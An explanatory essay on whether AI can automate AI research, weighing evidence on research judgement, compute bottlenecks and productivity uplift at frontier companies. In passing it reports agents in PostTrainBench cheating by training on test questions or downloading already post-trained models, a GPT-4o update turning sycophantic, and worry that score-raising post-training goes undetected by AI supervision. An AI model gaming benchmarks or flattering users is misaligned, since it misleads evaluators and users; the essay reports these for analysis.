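Developers depend less on human examples in mathematics and coding because they can use reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it has become more efficient. Biology suits it less because laboratory results are slower, noisier and more expensive.

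Lambert worries that automatic checks will favour whatever is easy to measure. Post-training can raise a model's scores while making it worse to use, and he doubts that AI supervision would detect this. In early 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. But his more recent writing also gives a reason for optimism. Companies spend heavily on reinforcement learning environments, and he says many are of very poor quality and could clearly be better. AI that helped fix them could improve models without any new human writing.

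A shortage of human data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. Models could improve quickly in fields where programs can check the answers and slowly in others, where companies with data from real use would have an advantage.

### Slow decisions

Somebody has to decide what automated researchers work on, however many a company has. A human researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide chips. Ball thinks this mixture of bureaucracy and office politics will be much harder to automate than coding. Lambert says most of the early improvements from language models have used less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that companies will let agents control billions of dollars' worth of compute. He considers this a small source of friction, but expects it to remain however good the models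 become.

If automated research worked very well, companies would have strong reasons to adapt to it. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better hardware. A company that sped up this decline would save a great deal on serving its customers and could spend the savings on more research. Rivals would also put pressure on any company whose managers were slow to decide.

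In 2025 Lambert suggested a test for this. If putting more compute into research produced extremely fast progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority. A fall in research's share of compute would therefore suggest that the feedback is weak. In September 2026 he added that companies preparing to go public may be unable to keep spending the same share on research, because investors will look more closely at their costs. That would make the test harder to interpret, since the share could fall for financial reasons even if the research was going well.

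By contrast, the introduction to Naam's essay quotes a post reporting that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, called AI's ability to do AI research the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. But a company can have this priority and still use most of its chips to serve customers, so how it divides its compute would be better evidence.

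## Whether AI can choose research directions as well as carry out experiments

A company could make research decisions faster by leaving more of them to AI, but only if AI chose well. Choosing well takes research judgement, the ability to pick worthwhile questions and experiments and to interpret the results. One Anthropic employee says people there currently come up with the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Some people think this division of labour will last because AI lacks judgement. Others think AI is acquiring judgement, or that people can keep supplying it while AI does the rest.

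### Why research judgement matters

If AI can't learn judgement, research can go only as fast as people come up with good ideas. Anthropic considers this unlikely but doesn't rule it out. More data and compute might not give AI whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one, and AI might then need a new design to replace the transformer. In the meantime, companies would compete even harder for the few people with the best judgement.

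If AI learns research judgement, hiring will matter less and chips will matter more, because a company could start as many research projects as it had the computing power to run. Anthropic points out that AI models were once bad at explaining jokes, working out what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, and then became good at all three. They could become good at research judgement too, but it is probably harder to learn from examples, because people know at once whether a joke is funny but can take years to find out whether a line of research was worth starting.

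People might also keep choosing the directions while AI does everything else. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound, because each researcher could direct far more projects than before. However, a researcher who could test only one idea a month presumably picked the best one. If AI lets them test ten, the other nine will on average be worse, and progress will be less than ten times as fast.

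Extra experiments can partly make up for poor judgement. Suppose one in 20 of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 100 of an AI system's. The AI system then needs five times as many experiments for each success. That may be practical if each experiment takes an hour on a small model, but not if each requires a training run lasting months. So an AI system with mediocre judgement could find many small improvements and still be a poor choice for deciding what goes into the next large run.

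### What "led by Claude" means

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Chan and colleagues date the 1% to March). This is the best-known figure for how independently AI works inside a frontier company. It is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which is meant to show the public how quickly AI is taking over its own development.

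According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

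The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. The 26% refers to work at AL4, where a person sets a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check the results and make the final decisions. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, gives Anthropic's example of a data pipeline that breaks overnight. An engineer gives Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a fix, deals with any new faults, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

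Fixing a pipeline takes skill and some judgement about where to look, but it doesn't require deciding whether the pipeline is worth fixing. Under Anthropic's definition, Claude could lead all of the company's research without choosing what to research. In August, none of the measured work was rated AL5, the level for work in which AI needs no human involvement.

The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where AI collaborates with people, one level below the threshold. With that much work just below the threshold, a modest improvement in the model or a slightly more generous rating can move a lot of it over at once. If the rating model had moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up a level, the figure would have been about 32%. 吕 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the line between collaborating and leading is subjective.

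Another weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. But if it applied the same standard in both months, leniency alone would not explain such a large increase, so the increase is more convincing than the rating for either month. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could check a sample of the ratings by hand. Comparing companies would also require a shared method, which doesn't yet exist.

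The minimal share of high-level planning in the output of OpenAI's agents seems to support the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI measured output in tokens. Cancelling a project takes one sentence, while carrying one out takes thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents made every decision. OpenAI sorted the output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to do, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Every kind grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs.

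Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from outside AI companies between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Most of these people were not AI researchers, and they may have done the planning because they knew what they wanted rather than because Claude would have planned badly.

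### Research with a fixed goal

AI research agents have succeeded most clearly when people set the goal and a program could measure progress. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

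In this kind of experiment, researchers train a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The weak model's own performance is the floor. The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap between them that a training method recovers:

share of gap recovered = (strong model's result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

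In Anthropic's study, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

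The agents did much more than follow instructions, but people had chosen both the problem and the score, and the comparison with human researchers favours the agents. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had. The agents could also try one method after another and keep whatever raised the score. Their best result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, perhaps because some of the improvement was specific to the small models tested. A researcher with good judgement might have noticed this earlier or chosen a different score.

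*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger piece of AI R&D. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, a benchmark on which to improve it, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It can search the web, collect data and choose any training method. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. But in one case an agent raised a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%.

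The developers had far more than ten hours and one chip, but they wanted models that were good at many things, while an agent had the easier job of raising only one score. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. These results are from early 2026 at the latest, and newer agents would probably do better.

A problem can require judgement even when the goal is clear. According to Chan and colleagues, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes research debugging tasks that the model fails but experienced researchers can complete, though they may need hours or days. In debugging, someone has to guess what might be wrong before testing it. Claude could find the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs by working through the settings one by one, but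 some of the bugs that GPT-6 Astra fails to resolve may not come with a list of possible causes to check.

The newest models still have trouble with ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report in which the group gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the first two have the highest ECI scores. These tasks differ from those inside OpenAI or Anthropic, but much of Epoch AI's work involves deciding which evidence to trust, which is also part of research judgement.

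### From an idea to a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, an automated system that generated and chose its own research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

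The paper reported that a method for helping neural networks generalise had not worked. A negative result can be useful, and the system did go from an idea to a paper that satisfied reviewers. But workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and the other two papers submitted would not have got in. People had also picked the three papers from a larger number. This early system could therefore sometimes produce an acceptable idea, but people still had to recognise which of its papers were worth submitting.

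Shadow evaluations are a stricter test. Evaluators give an AI system the question behind an unpublished paper, so the model can't have seen the answer in its training data, and the paper's authors grade its attempt. The authors know which approaches look promising but fail, so they may catch mistakes that an ordinary reviewer would miss. But they may also mark down a good approach because it isn't theirs. And the AI system is given a question that experts already considered worth months of work, so even a perfect grade would be little evidence that it could have found the question itself.

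### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has directly tested a smaller kind of judgement. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human or the AI chose better.

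Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. With only 129 cases, chance could easily shift either figure by eight percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison with its researchers, because it picked moments when they had chosen badly. Suppose such moments make up a tenth of all their decisions, and Claude makes the better choice in 64% of them but only 40% of the others. It would then make the better choice about 42% of the time overall.

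The judging was also uneven, because the judge knew that the human's choice had led to a detour, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. This would favour every model in the test and doesn't explain why later models did better than earlier ones, so the improvement is reasonable evidence that Claude's judgement about the next hour or two of work is getting better. Deciding what a team should do for the next year is further from what the test measured.

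Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, in which Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which research ideas would succeed. They gave models pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right 77% of the time on 1,585 new pairs, published too late to be in the original model's training data. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while 25 human experts scored 48.9%.

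If these results hold up, AI can learn at least part of research judgement from records of what worked, but it is unclear how large a part. The experts did about as well as chance, so picking a winner from short descriptions may not be what makes someone a good researcher. Every pair also came from published papers, so someone had already thought the ideas worth testing. On unpublished ideas, including some that AI had generated, the trained system's accuracy fell to 63.6%.

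Frontier companies should be able to do better, because they have records of thousands of unpublished experiments, including failures. Chan and colleagues say that no one else has comparable data on how AI research is done. If judgement can be learned from such records, the companies that have run the most experiments will have an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, since distilling a model would give them its answers without the records behind them.

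### Original ideas in mathematics

The proofs of autumn 2026 make it very hard to defend sceptics' further claim that AI can recombine what people know but can't have an original insight. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

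In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades by finding a fast algorithm, which uses no randomness, for the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify, in a passage Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

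People contributed more in some other cases. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he said that by the end "Claude far outpaced me". About 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is valid either way, but until the dispute is resolved, it is poor evidence that the agents came up with the method themselves.

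None of this shows that AI can set research priorities. Mathematicians had chosen these problems, some of them generations ago, and everyone in the field knew that a solution would matter. Computers can also check proofs line by line and reject wrong ones, so thousands of agents can pursue strange ideas at little risk. By contrast, a company that commits its next large training run to a strange idea may wait months for the result. If the model disappoints, either the idea or its execution may have been at fault, and nobody can know what a different choice would have produced.

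Still, the proofs required choosing which intermediate results to pursue before knowing whether they would help. A computer can confirm that a step is correct, but not that it will help complete the proof. AI evidently made many of these choices well. Parts of AI R&D are similar, such as the search for cheaper training methods. AI will probably take over the choice of directions in those parts first, while people keep deciding on the large runs for longer. How much of the research AI could then direct depends on how well experiments on small models predict what will work on large ones.

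## Whether experiments are limited by computing power

In the test by Wen, Si and colleagues, human experts did no better than chance at predicting which research idea would work better. AI companies therefore have to run experiments to test their ideas, which requires chips, and adding researchers doesn't increase the number of chips they have.

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a day, and its staff think of 100 worth running. If the company adds agents that propose another 900, it can still run only 100, and it may run fewer if the agents use some of the same chips. The extra ideas still help because the company can pick the best 100 of 1,000, but it is unlikely to make ten times the progress.

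*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data, and that extra compute helps with this more in some fields than in others. AI experiments run on chips, so a chip shortage matters more in AI research than it would in botany. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers can also wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has really improved a model.

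### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, a company that is short of chips can make up for it with more researchers. If σ is low, the extra researchers mostly wait. Economists often use a production function in which σ stays constant. Let *K* be experiment compute, *L* be research labour (human or AI) and γ (gamma) be the weight of compute. Research effort *R* is then:

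R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula fails when σ is exactly 1, because it would divide by zero. But as σ approaches 1, it turns into a simpler one, known as Cobb–Douglas:

R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

If labour and compute are equally important, γ is 0.5. Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives 10^0.5 (about 3.2) times the research effort. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the research effort.

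When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort has an upper limit, however much labour is added. When σ is zero, every experiment needs fixed amounts of labour and compute, so extra labour alone adds nothing. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
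|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

A hundredfold increase isn't far-fetched. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million automated researchers, and even 1% of them would be 100 times a staff of 2,000.

Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries accounted for about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is a third, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies research effort by only 4.6.

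That would still be a large speed-up, but progress would be less likely to keep accelerating. In the Cobb–Douglas case, fixed compute multiplies r, the returns to research effort, by labour's weight. The r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use would fall to 0.70 with equal weights and to 0.46 if labour's weight were a third, both below the threshold of 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) covers the other cases. If σ is above 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually stops mattering, and an explosion only requires r to be above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

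### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used to train each company's models. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should buy more compute per employee, and the increase should be larger the more easily it can replace people with chips.

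The baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it counts how many of these a company can run. It gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments produces no extra progress.

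The two versions give different results because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves and the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Over the period, wages fell as a share of the companies' research spending. If the companies needed compute, they were buying more of it as it got cheaper and using it in place of labour. If they needed large experiments, they were spending more on them even though their price had risen faster than wages, which suggests that researchers were a poor replacement for them.

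The second estimate rests on very weak data. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. The assumption also makes the second version fit the data better than it should, because that version uses training compute to help explain research compute, which they had calculated from training compute.

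The baseline has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ about the same. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The baseline estimate also drops to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, while the baseline estimate is above it. This may matter less than it seems, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 caps research effort at roughly 300 times its original level.

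Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The data also end before AI agents did much of the research, so they show how companies traded off chips against human researchers. AI agents might be better or worse than people at making up for a shortage of chips.

### Small experiments and large models

Chan and colleagues write that if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible.

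Small experiments could get around a shortage of computing power if their results carry over to large models. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. Chan and colleagues cite studies that already extrapolate from very small scales, and they think further research could plausibly improve such predictions.

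A single improvement of this kind lets researchers run many more experiments, but compute still limits how many. Whitfill and Wu note that the conditions for an explosion stay the same if the factor of 1,000 is fixed. For progress to keep accelerating, predictions would have to keep improving, so that experiments soon needed only a ten-thousandth of the compute, and then a hundred-thousandth.

There is also evidence that small models can mislead. One study's estimates of yearly gains in pretraining efficiency, 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, compound to 3.4-fold and 15.6-fold over three years. A team that worked only with small models would have seen about a fifth of the improvement, and might have dropped methods that help only at scale. Researchers can test a method at several small sizes to see whether its advantage grows, but they would still miss a method that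 shows no advantage at any of them.

Some improvements may also need more training compute before they work at all. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which *A* is the level of software, *T* is training compute and capability is:

C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Even perfect predictions from small experiments wouldn't help here, because the company lacks the compute to use what it has discovered. Real software probably depends less on scale than this, but the more it depends on scale, the less a company can gain on a fixed stock of chips.

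### Better choices and cheaper experiments

AI could also get more out of a fixed supply of compute by choosing experiments better. If AI raised the share of a company's ideas that work from one in 20 to one in ten, the same chips would produce twice as many successes. The evidence so far points to a smaller gain. The system trained by Wen, Si and colleagues picked the better of two unpublished ideas 63.6% of the time, so a company that tested only the system's picks would test the better idea about 1.27 times as often as one that tossed a coin. A company that starts with one success in 20 can increase its successes at most 20-fold through better choices. At that point every experiment succeeds, and any further gain would have to come from more valuable ideas.

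Companies could also waste less compute. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Agents are already good at some of the work needed to reduce this waste. But if chips are doing 30% of the calculations they are capable of, even perfect management could only roughly triple their output.

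Forethought suggests that better algorithms offer a more lasting solution, because they keep reducing the computing power an experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, an experiment that needed 1,000 chips for a day needs only 500, so the company can run two in place of one. However, the company can also use the same gain to build a next model as good as one that would previously have needed twice the compute. An experiment of the same relative size to that model needs 1,000 chips again, so Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Better algorithms therefore solve the problem only if researchers can learn enough from experiments that keep shrinking relative to the best model.

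More efficient inference doesn't have this drawback, since it frees chips for other work. In July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had, by itself, made several improvements that got more output from the same hardware. But OpenAI also said that demand for models was growing faster than capacity, so the freed chips may go to serving customers.

A company with more automated researchers than it can use could switch some of the chips running them to experiments. If researchers and experiments each started with half the chips, this would at most double the number of experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves to future research whether experiments would run short of computing power and how best to divide chips between researchers and experiments. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion may therefore be too easy to meet.

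### How companies divide their compute

The best figures on research compute come from OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for its released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
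|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models the companies never released. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying the leaders evidently doesn't remove the need for experiments. These shares don't show that a shortage of compute is holding research back, because a company would also spend heavily on experiments if they were cheap and informative.

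In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu assumed a third of a dollar of research compute for every dollar of training. The two figures may be compatible, because "training" can include more than the final runs of released models. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if it were the same factor every year. But the ratio is so uncertain for a single year that it is hard to be confident it stayed constant for a decade.

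Less is known about how companies divide compute between research and serving customers. Press reports collected by Epoch AI suggest that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which would put research at about 60% of the combined spending.

Anthropic's spending has since grown greatly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts the first nine months at $18.8 billion, so Anthropic spent more in the third quarter than in the entire first half. The total includes more than the costs of serving customers, but it doesn't show how much went to research, so outsiders can't apply Lambert's test of whether research is getting a larger or smaller share.

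Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have offered some clues, but Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained in early November that the company had not filed them. OpenAI is spending even more. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that figure also combines research with other uses.

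It is also unclear how much research compute goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, but it doesn't give the starting share, which must have been 1% or less because the final share can't exceed 100%. The share in July could have been 5%, which would have taken few chips away from experiments, or 50%, which would have matched the compute used for all other research combined.

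Companies haven't published how long their researchers wait for chips or how large their experiments are. If most of OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other R&D compute went to a few nearly full-size runs, more efficient algorithms would do little to shorten the wait. If its researchers learned most from thousands of small runs, each gain in efficiency would let them test more ideas.

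## How much AI speeds up individual researchers

Research also depends on labour, and AI companies have published more about their labour than about how they use their chips. They report how much code their engineers produce, how long their agents run and how much faster their staff feel they work. Few of these figures measure labour uplift, which is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it.

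### Faster coding and more research

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the 20 hours of coding shrink to five. The researcher then finishes the same work in 25 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast.

But code now takes less time to write, so the researcher may want more of it. If coding still fills half the week, the researcher writes four times as much code as before. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 100 hours, or 2.5 times as long, but nobody would have chosen to spend 80 of those hours on that code.

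Labour uplift in this example is between 1.6 and 2.5. It is at least 1.6 if the researcher uses the time well, because they could have kept their old mix of work. It is at most 2.5 because someone working 2.5 times as fast without AI could have done all the same work, and might have found a better use for some of the time. So coding speed and the amount of code can both rise fourfold while the gain to research is much smaller.

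The value of the extra work matters too. METR (2026) gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher can build quickly with AI but that isn't very important to the project. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the company evidently didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. Measures of speed can also miss some of the benefit, such as when AI makes possible a valuable experiment that nobody could have attempted before.

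### Anthropic's code figures

Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. By September the share was over 90%, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. Part of the rise since May may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The May figure covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude, whereas its leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when including scripts and experimental code.

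Code output per engineer has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which is not equivalent because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025. For the third quarter, Infobae reports more than 45 times the 2024 level.

If Anthropic counted the same way both times, code per engineer rose 5.6-fold in one quarter. Better models and more agents running at once could explain some of the increase, but useful engineering is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast.

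The figures are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer's code output is eight times what it was in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the entire 2024 output. If output is 45 times as high and Claude wrote 90%, the rest is 4.5 times the 2024 output, and engineers are surely not typing that much more than they used to. Anthropic says that its tracing has gaps and that the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include automatically generated code, which may account for much of the difference.

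AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, ten open-source developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, though it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

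In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implied about labour uplift. He used the Cobb–Douglas formula, with code and all other research work as the two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5 and assumed that AI helped only with code. Writing eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

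Kwa then repeated the calculation with different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Let *g* be how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, *M* the increase in code and *U* labour uplift. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The table gives Kwa's results for eight times the code, and adds what the same formulas imply for 45 times.

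| σ | Coding speed-up, if M = 8 | Share of time now spent coding, if M = 8 | Uplift, if M = 8 | Uplift, if M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

With eight times the code, σ hardly affects the estimate of uplift. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce so much, which leaves a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the increase. These effects almost cancel out when *M* is near 7.4, as it happened to be in the second quarter. When *M* is 45, they don't cancel out, and uplift could be anywhere from about 4 to 12 even if every line were as useful as before.

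Kwa also considered that AI might speed up routine code much more than important code. This lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and he settled on about 2.5.

The uplift depends heavily on β, the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa kept β at 0.5 throughout, though he wrote that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if it is 0.7. Uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time.

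Wordier code would also reduce the estimate. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, which is the central figure from METR's trial, the real increase is 4.4-fold and uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times, though the newer models were not much wordier.

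Researchers may also be producing code that hardly helps their research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a web page for watching long agent runs, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If AI made code 1.5 times as long and half of it had almost no value, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7-fold and uplift would fall to 1.6. People may spend more time programming because agents make it fun, which would break the model's assumption that they always do what helps research most.

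Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had coding agents.

### Estimates from staff

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 of its researchers, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

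Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the labour uplift was much lower than 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guesses that it was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and stresses that he has little confidence in either number. He believes well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

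Greenblatt's main complaint is that "four times as productive" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI helps as much as having four times the staff, which would be a much smaller gain. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although some of that work might not have been worth doing. The share of work that AI does, such as the 26% that Anthropic says Claude led in August, is even harder to convert into labour uplift.

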